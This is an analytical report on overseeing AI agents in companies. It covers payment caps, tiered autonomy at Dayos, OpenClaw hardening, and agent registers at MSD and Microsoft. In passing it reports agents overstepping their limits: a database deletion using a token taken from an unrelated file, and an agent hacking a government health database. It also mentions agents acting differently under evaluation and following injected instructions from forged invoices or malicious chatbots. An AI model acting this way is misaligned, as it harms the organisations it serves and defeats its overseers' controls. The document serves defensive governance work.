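| Reading invoices and drafting payments | Acceptable with limits | A reasonable start if the agent sees nothing sensitive |
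| Releasing payments | Acceptable with approval, perhaps only above a set amount | Not yet, and with human approval if the company does it anyway |
| Introduction | Gradual | Gradual, with less autonomy after failures |

The guides agree on most of the table. IMDA offers a practical solution even for the condition about sensitive data, using the example of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Bank details and salaries stay in secure hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes for employees. The wholesaler could do something similar with ordinary software. Its agent would request a payment to supplier 114, and the payment system would look up the account number. A forged invoice could not redirect the money to a thief's account, because the agent could not enter new bank details.

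The guides differ on whether the agent should release payments, and the extra work created by the stricter advice depends on the size of the company. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a payment, checking all 400 of the wholesaler's monthly payments takes about 13 hours. If the agent releases the 300 small ones itself, the clerk needs a little over 3 hours. The stricter advice therefore adds 10 hours of work a month, which is a small amount for the protection it gives.

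If a company pays 100,000 invoices a month with the same mix of sizes, checking every invoice takes about 3,300 hours a month, or roughly 20 full-time clerks. Checking only the large payments takes about 830 hours, or 5 clerks. IMDA's point about scale matters much more for this company than for the wholesaler.

Letting the agent release small payments also changes the scope of harm. If the payment system limits unapproved payments to 1,000 dollars each and 10,000 dollars a day in total, the most the company can lose in a day is 10,000 dollars. A failure that nobody notices for a working week could cost 50,000 dollars. The large company would need a much higher daily limit and so could lose more, though it would probably also have more money to absorb the loss.

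### Whether high-harm uses should wait

People who want to go ahead now can argue that strong controls make a dangerous job acceptable. Each month at Terminal 3, the head of human resources issues the payroll agent a new credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Singapore's financial regulator and a group of financial firms have proposed a similar system for the whole industry. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the system checks and records each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out, and firms have tested it in areas including payments. The regulator's reason is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to supervise. The fair comparison is with human clerks, who also make mistakes such as paying forged invoices.

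This is promising, but the evidence comes from the companies that built the controls. Terminal 3's case study explains how its limits work without giving an error rate or a comparison with its previous payroll process.

The argument for waiting rests on that lack of evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider current tests so incomplete that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible". Small changes in wording can alter the results, and an agent may behave differently during an evaluation. A company that can't verify its controls can't know whether they have made a dangerous job safe. It loses some efficiency by waiting, but it may permanently lose money or data if it goes ahead and the job turns out to be unsafe.

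Both positions have a gap. The agencies don't explain how anyone would recognise that standards have matured, so it's unclear how long the wait would last. Evidence also can't accumulate unless somebody uses agents in harder jobs. IMDA lets the company judge its own risk, but the company stands to save money and so has a reason to judge that risk leniently.

Singapore is also stricter than the contrast suggests. In a written answer to parliament, MDDI (2026) said organisations shouldn't allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. IMDA advises against using the standard version of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, for financial transactions. So Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies both want a person to approve large payments, but they disagree about whether that approval and the other controls are enough to justify using an agent for such payments today.

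The answer probably depends on the kind of control. The wholesaler can check a 1,000-dollar cap in a minute by having the agent try to pay 1,001 dollars. The agencies' doubts about testing apply much more to controls that rely on a model's judgement, such as a filter for malicious instructions, because nobody can try every attack. It therefore seems reasonable to let an agent make payments if a simple, tested cap keeps the worst loss affordable, but much less reasonable to let one change security settings across a hospital's network, where no such cap exists and a reviewer may not notice which change is dangerous.

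### Too cautious or too general?

ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarised the agencies' advice as using agents only where strictly necessary. Xage's *Before AI Agents Capture the Keys to the Enterprise* objects that organisations will adopt agents anyway. Xage sells security products to companies that do, but it is probably right, and advice to hold back has little effect on a company that has already decided to adopt them.

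The British agency replies, in a text that New Business republished, that its approach is "cautious but practical". It accepts that organisations want the benefits of agents and tells them to start small. The Five Eyes guide is also still useful to a company that ignores its advice on low-risk tasks, because most of it is about running agents securely.

Others find the guide too general. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* argues that the agencies identify the problem and that Forrester's own framework, AEGIS, shows how to solve it. Forrester, a research and advisory company, has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also praises the agencies' caution.

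The Five Eyes guide makes more than a hundred recommendations, from limits on an agent's use of computing resources to cryptographic proof that the agent is running unmodified code, but it doesn't put them in order of priority. A company with one IT employee can't carry out all of them and has to work out for itself which to do first. IMDA's guide is easier to follow because it goes through the decisions in order and includes examples from companies, but it also leaves a small company to work out which controls it can skip.

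### Voluntary advice and missing tests

Both guides are voluntary, but existing laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to agents. Members of Singapore's parliament have asked several times whether this will change. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger and said it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked about mandatory rules for high-consequence uses. MDDI (2026) replied that controls should match a system's risk and autonomy, and referred Cai to an earlier answer on regulation.

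The question became more pressing after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, calls this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. In October a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks for more autonomous systems. A week later IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, links the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways. IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

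Neither guide reports a test of whether its controls reduce incidents. The closest evidence is in IMDA's case studies. Knovel, an AI consultancy, tested an agent at the property company City Developments by logging in to seven accounts with different access rights and trying to extract information beyond each account's rights. Google and three Singaporean agencies tried out agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one trial, an agent helping people apply for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. In another, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to.

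These tests revealed weaknesses that the deployers could fix before launch, but they didn't compare the same agent with and without a control. A large company could make that comparison fairly cheaply. It could send a thousand test invoices, fifty of them forged, through its payment agent in a sandbox, then repeat the run with a spending cap, a fixed supplier list or a human reviewer, and count how many forged invoices the agent paid in each run.

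## A small company: how Dayos sets its agent's freedom by task

Few small companies have time to run a thousand test invoices through an agent. Dayos, a Singapore software company, used a quicker method when it handed its IT support to an agent. It sorted support requests by type and decided beforehand how much the agent could do with each. Built In Singapore's directory entry, *Dayos*, lists 50 employees, but the founding year it lists differs from the one the company gives, so the employee count may also be wrong.

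Dayos built the agent on Hero, a platform it sells, so it isn't a typical small company. IMDA included the case in its framework, and Dayos (2026) retold it in a May press release that also lists Hero's prices. All the figures come from the company, and neither account gives an error rate.

### Three questions and three tiers

Dayos employees used to send their IT requests through ServiceNow, a widely used ticketing system. The agent that replaced it reads each ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, according to IMDA, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

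1. Severity: how bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
2. Reversibility: can anyone undo the action?
3. Feasibility of human oversight: can a person realistically review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into a control tier, a class of tasks with the same level of risk and the same required controls.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
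|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the ticket |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate, partly reversible | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between programs | Propose a fix and carry it out if an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | High, hard to reverse | Software releases, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

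In Tier 1 the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who sent the ticket can accept it or object until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer reads a selection of these records every two weeks. In Tier 2 the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up the probable cause with a proposed fix, which a qualified engineer must approve. People do all the Tier 3 work. Dayos says it may reconsider some of those tasks once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective.

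The method has an advantage over deciding whether to trust an agent in general, because the same agent can be free to answer status enquiries but excluded from software releases. Scoring a few dozen types of ticket once is also much less work than judging every ticket as it arrives.

Dayos says the changeover took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The savings figure leaves out engineers' time, audits and the cost of running Hero. A customer who saved the same fees and paid $60,000 a year for Hero's cheapest plan would keep about half the savings.

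The share of automated tickets is also unclear. In IMDA's account, Tier 1 makes up 60 percent of all tickets and is fully automated. In a June press release, Dayos (2026) reported that the agent resolves 60 percent of *Tier 1* tickets, which would be 36 percent of the total. The discrepancy may be loose wording, but a company planning its support staff would need to know who handles the remaining Tier 1 tickets, which would be 24 percent of the total.

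### Access that nobody can take back

Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible and lets the agent handle them, but it also bars the agent from changing permissions, and granting someone access changes a permission. Perhaps Dayos means that the agent can give employees access to programs their jobs already entitle them to use, while only a person can change what a job entitles them to. That would be sensible, but neither account includes this distinction.

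Suppose a sales assistant asks for access to the HR folder to look up the holiday policy, and the agent grants it, but the folder also contains everyone's salaries. An engineer can remove the access in a minute, but the sales assistant still knows what their colleagues earn.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a fully restorable action. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or used the changed state. The salary folder fails the third condition. The paper classes changes to access and credentials as "hard to recover" and recommends asking a person each time. Password resets change credentials, so two of Dayos's three examples of safe tickets would need approval on this scale.

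Their scale isn't a settled standard either. Sufi reviewed the draft ratings of 148 agent tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with only 75. Of the rest, 67 moved to a class for actions that are harder to undo, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen the tool's changes. A company that sorts its tickets quickly will probably get some wrong.

The risk of reading data is also easy to underrate. An agent that has read the salary list can repeat it to whoever asks, even though reading leaves the file unchanged. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts reading a file and querying a database among the actions that don't change the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi also give most reading the lowest class, but their software requires approval for any later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. When they replayed recorded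 agent runs, they found that this rule would have stopped all 29 of the attack actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simple read/write rule. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. It caught the additional 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

The employee's confirmation in Tier 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the employee is the one who wants the access. The sales assistant can tell whether the agent understood the request, but has no authority to decide whether they should see the salaries. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend placing human checks before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the one who gave the task. Here, those people are the colleagues whose salaries are in the file. The head of HR is the natural approver, because they know what is in the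 folder and an engineer may not.

Dayos could fix this by splitting the category. The agent could grant access that appears on a list of what each job needs, set a date for that access to expire, and send every other request to whoever is responsible for the data. For password resets, it could send the link only to the phone number already on file, so an impostor who requested a reset wouldn't receive it.

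The agent might also misjudge a ticket and handle a permission change as a routine request. Dayos says that access controls on the agent's tools block unauthorised actions whatever the agent's reasoning. But an agent that grants access requests needs a tool for changing access, so the controls can't block every permission change, and the tool itself has to reject changes to the sensitive folders.

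A company copying the method also has to decide what to do when the answers to the three questions conflict. For example, switching off everyone's email is severe but easy to reverse, while a message telling customers the wrong opening hours is mild but can't be recalled. Waghmare and Sufi assign the class according to the worst effect, which is a reasonable default for severity and reversibility too. The question about oversight is easier to misuse. If nobody has time to review a harmful task, that is a reason to keep the agent away from it, but a company could mistake it for a reason to automate the task fully.

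### What an audit every two weeks can find

No engineer sees a Tier 1 ticket before the agent acts, so Dayos depends on the audits to find mistakes that employees don't report. Dayos says the reviewer checks a cross-section of the records but doesn't give a sample size.

Suppose the agent closes 600 tickets in two weeks and gets 1 percent of them wrong, which is six tickets. The reviewer picks 30 at random and recognises every error on sight. The chance of catching at least one is roughly:

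chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size) = 1 − 0.99^30 = 26%

About three audits in four would therefore find no errors, and a manager could easily read that as good news. An agent that got 5 percent of its tickets wrong would still pass more than one audit in five. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the six errors, the reviewer would have to check about 235 tickets. At two minutes each, that takes nearly eight hours, while the sample of 30 takes one hour.

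Repeating the audit five times over ten weeks raises the chance of catching at least one error to 78 percent. But the agent will have made 30 errors by then, and the reviewer will have seen one or two of them on average. Random sampling is a decent way to estimate how often the agent fails, but it is unlikely to catch a particular error, such as the ticket that opened the salary folder.

Delay also makes errors harder to undo, so an action that was fully reversible on the day may be only partly reversible by the time of the audit. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy after someone else had edited it erased the later edit in all eight trials. If an agent changes an accounting category on Monday and the accounts team spends two weeks recording transactions under it, restoring the copy saved before the change destroys those two weeks of work.

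It would be better to check every ticket where a mistake found late would do harm. If 60 of the 600 tickets granted access, the reviewer could check all 60 in two hours and take a small random sample of the rest. The reviewer should also look up each permission in the system itself instead of relying only on the agent's account. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also produce the explanation that justifies it.

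### Few people, few systems

Dayos's second tier, like Amazon's peer review, needs an engineer, and many smaller companies don't have one. *How Can SMBs Keep Up With AI Governance?* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Matt Warner, who runs the security company Blumira, on organisations with only one or two IT people for everything. These organisations have no security staff to notice when an agent behaves strangely.

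Small companies also have trouble separating duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the rules that federal agencies follow to prevent errors and fraud, and other organisations can adopt them. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) applies the same principles to large and small bodies but acknowledges that separating duties is harder in small ones, because a few people hold most of the authority. If a firm's owner sets up the payment agent, approves its payments and checks the bank statement, nobody else will notice a mistake. GAO suggests extra review of the most important processes and checks of randomly chosen transactions. A firm's outside accountant could do both.

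A small firm also has less money to absorb a loss, and one deletion can stop the whole business, as it did at PocketOS. This makes prevention more valuable. GAO generally considers prevention cheaper, since an organisation that pays first and tries to recover the money later may never get it back.

A few people who run many agents soon reach oversight saturation. Suppose a firm has three staff and 20 agents, each performing 40 actions a day. If 30 percent of the 800 actions needed approval, as 30 percent of Dayos's tickets do, and each approval took three minutes, the staff would spend a combined 12 hours a day on approvals. An owner with one free hour a day can review only 20 actions properly. The firm therefore has to reserve approval for the 20 most dangerous actions and put fixed limits on the rest. If more than 20 are dangerous, the firm has too many agents or has given them the wrong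 jobs.

Small firms have some advantages. GAO mentions that their managers are closer to the work and talk directly to staff. The owner of a ten-person firm can probably spend one afternoon listing every system the firm uses and another testing each agent's limits. The owner may also notice an odd payment because they know the supplier, and can switch off every agent without calling a meeting.

However, much of this knowledge is not written down. TechInformed describes business records full of duplicate customers and outdated products, with exceptions that only one employee remembers. An agent that doesn't know a customer has an agreement to pay late might send them a threatening reminder. TechInformed therefore suggests starting with work such as internal search and invoice review, and leaving finance approvals and customer disputes until later.

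Permissions in small firms also tend to be loose. IMDA's rule of thumb is that an agent should have no more access than its user, but this gives little protection if every employee can open every folder. According to TechInformed, Anthropic's Claude for Small Business, which connects an AI model to accounting, sales and office software, keeps a firm's existing permissions and asks for approval before sensitive actions. That means it also keeps any permissions that are too broad. Warner advises reviewing permissions in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace before connecting an agent. This review costs little and should come first.

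### Singapore's advice on OpenClaw

A small firm's first agent may be one that an employee installed at home and liked. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It began as a hobby project and spread quickly after its release in November 2025. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) collects advice from Singaporean agencies and from companies that had tried it, including Grab and Microsoft.

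By default, OpenClaw can open any file that the person who installed it can open, including stored passwords and keys. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone in the channel. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, over ten of them critical.

IMDA advises against a single agent that can do everything. A design studio might instead have one agent for its calendar and another for its website code. If a malicious meeting invitation hijacks the calendar agent, the attacker can disrupt appointments but can't change the website. This works only if the agents share no passwords and neither follows instructions from the other.

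Each agent should have its own accounts, so that the owner can see in the logs which agent did what and can cancel an agent's account without locking out an employee. It should run without administrator rights on a dedicated device or a separate cloud server, never on a work laptop that holds sensitive files. IMDA wants the open-source version kept away from sensitive data and from any system the business can't do without. For a small firm, this may cost little more than a spare computer and some new accounts.

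IMDA also says that the off switch, the network restrictions and the logs must be somewhere the agent can't change them. OpenClaw stores its logs by default in a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart, so a firm could lose its only record of an incident by rebooting. Before launch, somebody should ask the agent to do things it isn't allowed to do, and also tell it to clean up a folder and check that it waits for approval. After a break-in, the firm should rebuild the agent from a clean copy, because malicious instructions in its memory can survive a restart.

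Some of IMDA's advice is too demanding for a firm without technical staff. IMDA recommends an intermediary service that adds the real password to each of the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees it. This would stop the agent from leaking the password, but someone has to set up and maintain the service. IMDA also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long, which is difficult for a firm that bought the agent because nobody was free to do the work. It accepts time limits as an alternative. The firm could easily schedule a shutdown at six each evening, but it would lose the work the agent would have done overnight. IMDA presents its advice as practical experience and doesn't report how many incidents the measures prevented.

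### A minimum for a few staff and many agents

None of these sources gives a minimum set of controls for such a firm. The following list combines their advice with lessons from the database deletions, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. List every agent, the systems it can reach and the person who answers for it. A spreadsheet can do the job of a large company's agent register.
2. Give each agent a narrow job and its own accounts, and run it away from the staff's computers and without administrator rights. Keep payroll, customer records and live databases out of reach.
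3. Set spending caps and read-only access in the bank account and the software, where a prompt can't override them, and then try to break them.
4. Keep a daily backup that no agent can open, and restore it once to make sure it works.
5. Require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo and for any new access to private data. The person who wants the access can't be the one who approves it.
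6. Store the logs where the agents can't alter them. Each week, check every payment and every grant of access, plus a random handful of other actions.
7. Make sure two people know how to stop all the agents, and stop them automatically when nobody is at work.

The first four take a few days to set up and little time afterwards, so they suit a firm where nobody can watch the agents all day. Approval and weekly checks take staff time as long as the agents run, so the firm should add agents only while it can keep up with both. If a job can't be done within these limits, for example because the agent would need the whole payroll file, a person should keep doing it, as people at Dayos still do with software releases.

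## Large organisations: agent registers and approval routes at MSD and Microsoft

A spreadsheet is enough to track agents as long as one person knows them all. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that more than 500,000 apps and agents were enabled inside the company, for about 200,000 employees and 105,000 vendor staff. Nobody can know what all of them do, so a company of this size needs a systematic way to find the agents that could do serious harm.

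IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents that multiply without central management. Some are unknown to the security team. An employee might build one on a laptop to summarise complaints, for example, without the team learning that it reads customers' addresses. Others duplicate each other. If three departments each build an agent to answer questions about travel expenses, and only one updates its agent when the policy changes, employees get different answers depending on which agent they ask. Agents can also keep credentials they no longer need, which might still give them access to the sales database two years after their builder changed jobs. Suppliers may add agents to software that a company has used for years, such as a payroll program, without anyone at the company deciding to deploy them.

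### Three review routes at MSD

MSD, the drug company known in the United States as Merck & Co., has 75,000 employees. It uses agents to help prepare protocols (plans) for clinical trials and to review clinical documents. According to IMDA, MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent can do, what data it accesses and how closely people oversee it.

Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, so employees can start using them quickly. Those at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. Those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects for review. These architects look at how a new system would affect the existing ones. MSD also tests the higher-level agents where appropriate.

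The main advantage of separate routes is that specialists can spend their time on the few agents that need it. Microsoft's *Agent transformation stories* reports that the American insurer State Farm has more than 3,000 agents but only 41 "production-level builds". If a full review took 40 hours, reviewing 3,000 agents would take 120,000 hours, or a year's work for about 67 people, while reviewing 41 would take one person about a year.

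This only works if agents go through the right approval route. The person describing an agent to reviewers usually wants it approved quickly, and an agent that could only read documents in March may have permission to edit them by June. A company can reduce both problems by checking each agent's permissions in the company's own systems instead of relying on a form, and by repeating the review whenever those permissions expand.

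MSD sorts whole agents, whereas Dayos sorted tasks. One dangerous job should therefore put an MSD agent on the heavy route, even if its nine other jobs are harmless. That gives its builder a good reason to drop the dangerous job or move it to a separate agent.

### The gateway and the vendors' agents

MSD requires technical measures beyond monitoring for the highest levels of agency. When IMDA published the case in May 2026, MSD was still building a policy check into its AI gateway, a central service that agents' requests pass through. The check will apply the company's rules to requests while the agent is running, and MSD won't enable higher levels of autonomy until the check is in place.

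Deloitte's *AI observability and monitoring* describes one way to build such a check. For each approved action, the system issues a short-lived signed token that lists the agent, the permitted action and its details, how long the permission lasts, and the policy version. The gateway blocks any request that doesn't match its token. For example, an agent might have a token to move one patient's visit from Tuesday to Thursday. If hidden text in a document leads the agent to request a change to the patient's dose instead, the gateway blocks the request.

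The gateway can't check whether Thursday was the right day. It also can't stop an agent that finds another way in, as PocketOS's agent did with a token from an unrelated file, so the trial database has to reject every request that doesn't come through the gateway. MSD has not reported results from its check, but its order of work is sensible, because withholding autonomy for a few months is much easier than taking it away from agents that departments already rely on.

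MSD also restricts agents that come with purchased software. By default, they can work only within their vendor's own products. For example, an agent in the HR software could answer questions about leave but couldn't change anything in another vendor's accounting system. MSD does this because vendors test their agents inside their own products, while actions that cross from one product to another may not have been thoroughly tested.

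This default limits how far a failure can spread, but the HR agent can still do whatever the HR software allows, and that software may hold everybody's salary. The limit is also weaker when one vendor's products cover most of the company. MSD has a deal with Google Cloud worth up to $1 billion, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It plans to use Google's Gemini Enterprise throughout research and development, and other Google-based AI in manufacturing, marketing and corporate functions. An agent confined to Google's products could then reach a lot of MSD's data, so MSD would need further limits within those products.

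A company that buys agents can also ask for better controls before signing. IMDA suggests asking vendors for narrow access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of the tools each agent used. If the vendor can't provide them, the company can choose another vendor or keep sensitive data out of the product.

### Who may build what at Microsoft

Microsoft has published much more detail than MSD, but it sells the tools it describes. Its agent register is part of Agent 365, which costs 15 dollars per user per month, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). At that price, a company with 75,000 users would pay 13.5 million dollars a year.

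Microsoft controls most agents through the tool an employee uses to build them. The simplest tools produce agents that can only look things up, so Microsoft doesn't have to examine each one. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes four groups of tools:

| Tool | Open to | What its agents can do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint's agent builder | Everyone | Answer questions from the documents on a SharePoint site | None |
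| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Everyone | Also use websites and other approved sources | None |
| Copilot Studio | All roles | Carry out tasks and, in some cases, change data | Full review before a task-performing agent enters the company catalogue |
| Microsoft Foundry and Agent Toolkit | Developers | Automate work across many systems | Full review before wide publication |

The full review covers security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI and the environment in which the agent was built. In its April slides, Microsoft sorts agents into four colours for publication. Green agents get automatic approval, and yellow ones can go live while they are still under review. Amber agents have to wait for approval, and red ones need a high-risk exception. The yellow route saves time, but like any review after publication, it suits only agents whose mistakes are reversible.

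The rules for third-party apps are stricter. New apps are off by default, and they must have Microsoft's certification and pass procurement and governance checks. Employees can request an app but can't grant it access to company data themselves.

Microsoft's data rules also apply to agents. The company uses four labels: public, general (open to all staff), confidential (for limited distribution) and highly confidential (for named people only). The administrator of a SharePoint site chooses a default label, which files on the site normally inherit. Microsoft's tools follow these labels, so an employee who builds an agent doesn't have to write a data policy for it. Software also scans for stray credentials and unprotected sensitive information. Such a scan might have found the token that PocketOS's agent used.

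Labels work only if they are correct. Microsoft has about 620,000 SharePoint sites, and a payroll file with the wrong label might go unnoticed on one of them for years because no employee has a reason to open it. An agent that searches every document its user may read could find the file in seconds. Microsoft therefore advises companies to look for overshared files and clean up their data, even if this delays their first agents.

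### Agent identity and the register

Like a small firm's OpenClaw agents, each agent in a large company needs its own credential, called an agent identity, so that administrators can trace its actions and switch it off separately. IMDA recommends an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. In a common arrangement, the agent's platform signs each request with a secret key it holds, and the receiving system checks the signature against that agent's public key.

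The identity should lead to an accountable owner, and the logs should record whether the agent was acting on its own or for a particular person. The agent shouldn't be able to transfer its permissions to another agent. Least privilege and IMDA's rule of thumb about the user's own access together make those permissions the overlap of two lists:

agent's permissions = what the task needs ∩ what the authorising person may do

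Suppose a sales manager can read orders from France and Spain and change French discounts. The manager wants an agent to write a report on French orders by Friday. The agent only needs to read French orders, so it gets that permission and loses it on Friday evening. If the report also required salary data, the system would refuse access because the manager can't see salaries. If the manager moves to another department on Wednesday, the system has to check the agent's permissions against the manager's new ones, or the agent will keep access that the manager has lost.

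The rule is harder to apply when several people use the same agent. According to Microsoft's guide, the access of simple agents depends on what their creators can see, but Microsoft says elsewhere that agents use only data their users may already see. If a finance director shares an agent with an intern, and the agent uses the director's access, it could tell the intern about planned redundancies. Using the intern's access would prevent this, but the agent might then be unable to answer the question the director built it for. Microsoft checks which identity an agent uses as part of its risk assessment.

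Futurum Group's *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class* distinguishes three kinds of agent: those that use a user's delegated access, those that run in the background on their own credentials, and those that join a team with their own permissions. Microsoft lets employees "hire" agents of the third kind, which have a mailbox, file storage and a manager. Agents with their own credentials can keep working after the person who set them up has left, so they most need somebody to remember to retire them.

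Microsoft's agent register records each agent's owner, intended users, current status, the platform its builder used and the places where people can find it. It also shows what data the agent can access. Administrators can search the register for agents that have no owner, that nobody uses or that duplicate another. They also look for agents that suddenly become popular, since a fault in one would affect many people.

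A register that relies on employees to report their agents will miss the ones that matter most here. Microsoft says Agent 365 also covers "shadow agents", which nobody has approved, and according to Futurum Group it can discover agents such as OpenClaw on employees' computers. It can't be expected to find an agent that an employee runs at home on a private account. Microsoft's slides from April describe its risk detection as having "partial blind spots".

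### One agent from request to retirement

Suppose a buyer in Microsoft's purchasing department wants help with supplier contracts. The buyer first builds an agent in SharePoint that answers questions about the contracts on the department's site. This agent needs no review, because a colleague who can't open the site shouldn't get anything from the agent, and if it misreads a contract, somebody can check the original.

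A month later, the buyer wants the agent to change delivery dates in the contract database. SharePoint's tool can't do this, so the buyer rebuilds the agent in Copilot Studio and tests it in a personal environment. Sharing limits keep early mistakes small at this stage. Microsoft's guide allows sharing with up to ten people, while the April slides describe personal environments with no sharing at all.

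The purchasing department then asks to add the agent to the company catalogue. Reviewers look at its data, its actions, its security and the identity it uses. Since it can change contracts, they would probably put it on the amber route, where it has to wait for approval. They might also limit it to the delivery-date field, so that a failure can't alter prices. The agent gets its own identity, and the register lists who is responsible for it and who may use it.

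Microsoft's general policy requires two owners for each agent, at least one of them a full-time employee, although it doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents. A second owner makes it less likely that an agent will be left without one. For example, if 10 percent of owners left or changed jobs each year, 10,000 out of 100,000 agents would become ownerless annually with one owner each, compared with 1,000 if each had two owners who left independently. The second figure would be higher in practice, because two people on the same team may lose their jobs in the same reorganisation.

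Once the agent is running, its owners must periodically confirm that it is still needed and follows the rules (attestation). New agents from professional developers have 14 days to comply with Microsoft's policies. In Microsoft's experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance later, when the company introduces new policies or deadlines. For example, the contract agent could meet every requirement at launch and fail a new logging rule a year later, even if nobody had changed the agent.

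When the buyer leaves Microsoft, the second owner takes over and should find a replacement. If both owners have left, Microsoft's policy is to delete the agent. Agents in a personal environment disappear with that environment when their owner leaves, and an agent on a SharePoint site depends on the site's compliance checks. In April, Microsoft had still not decided on some of the automation for this.

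Deleting an agent that has no owner can disrupt the work of people who still rely on it, such as purchasing staff who need it to update delivery dates. It would be safer to cancel the agent's credential first, so that it can't act, and delete it a few weeks later if nobody has complained. Whoever retires the agent should also remove its scheduled tasks and connections but keep the logs, because someone may discover a wrong date long afterwards.

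### What Microsoft has learned so far

Microsoft started with five administrators who looked after AI part-time and met weekly. It later realised it had left out the people who manage mailboxes, files and laptops, all of which agents now use, and it added two full-time AI administrators. According to Redmond Channel Partner, getting all these teams to meet each week and make decisions from the same facts was harder than the technology, which the product manager Garima Tiwari had expected to be the hardest part of the project.

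The register lets administrators answer some questions quickly. When an agent called Cowork became Microsoft's most widely used within weeks, they could analyse the activity of its 58,000 users in minutes. But Microsoft says the system is unfinished. In these accounts, it describes the procedures in detail but gives almost no evidence of their effect, and it doesn't report how many ownerless agents it found, how long its reviews take or whether incidents have become rarer.

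### The CASE design

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, describe a design for organisations at least as large, based partly on systems they have operated across more than a hundred markets. They argue that a company has to govern single agents, groups of interacting agents, the people who supervise them and the whole fleet, and that each needs different methods. An agent goes through nine stages:

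1. A team builds the agent from a template that already includes its purpose, a budget and a limit on how many steps it can take.
2. The team stores the code, prompts, policies and tool permissions together as one version.
3. Automated checks refuse to launch the agent if its monitoring is incomplete, its permissions are too broad or it has undeclared connections to other agents.
4. The platform runs the agent and gives it an identity of its own.
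5. The agent reaches tools and data only through a gateway, which checks each action and can reverse it.
6. The platform logs everything the agent does.
7. The company lists the agent in its register.
8. Other developers find the agent there and connect to it through the gateway.
9. The company also registers the tools and data sources themselves.

Storing all of an agent's settings, including its prompt and permissions, as one version lets an engineer restore them together. If an engineer improves the prompt and widens the permissions on the same day, and the agent then starts making mistakes, restoring only the old prompt leaves the wider permissions in place.

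The design also adjusts an agent's autonomy according to its record. The company sets a target for correct decisions and works out how many errors this allows, a number called the error budget:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

An agent that makes 50,000 decisions a month with a target of 99.9 percent has an error budget of 50 errors a month. While most of the budget is left, the company can give the agent more freedom. As the budget runs down, the company sends more of the agent's decisions to people, and when it reaches zero, the company stops giving the agent any new freedom. This works well for agents that make many small decisions, but a payment agent that can lose 2 million dollars at once could ruin its company with one error, when the budget still allows 49 more. Telukunta and colleagues therefore keep human approval for actions with serious consequences.

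They also warn of a "zero-touch deployment paradox". Automated launches make it easy to add agents, but the number of pairs that could affect each other grows much faster than the number of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Most of those pairs never interact, which is why teams must declare their agents' connections as part of the automated checks. In the systems the three ran, the bottleneck shifted from launching agents to expanding the company's oversight. They also found that shutdown and rollback procedures became unreliable unless staff practised them.

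The evidence for the design is mixed. Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 documented failures and found that 51 involved more than one of their four areas. They had expected many failures to come from interactions between agents or poor supervision, but under their own rules they traced 52 of the 62 primarily to the single agent. A language model classified the failures, and the first author settled disagreements. When they gave the same task to another company's model, its classifications matched the original model's less often than the original model's had matched each other.

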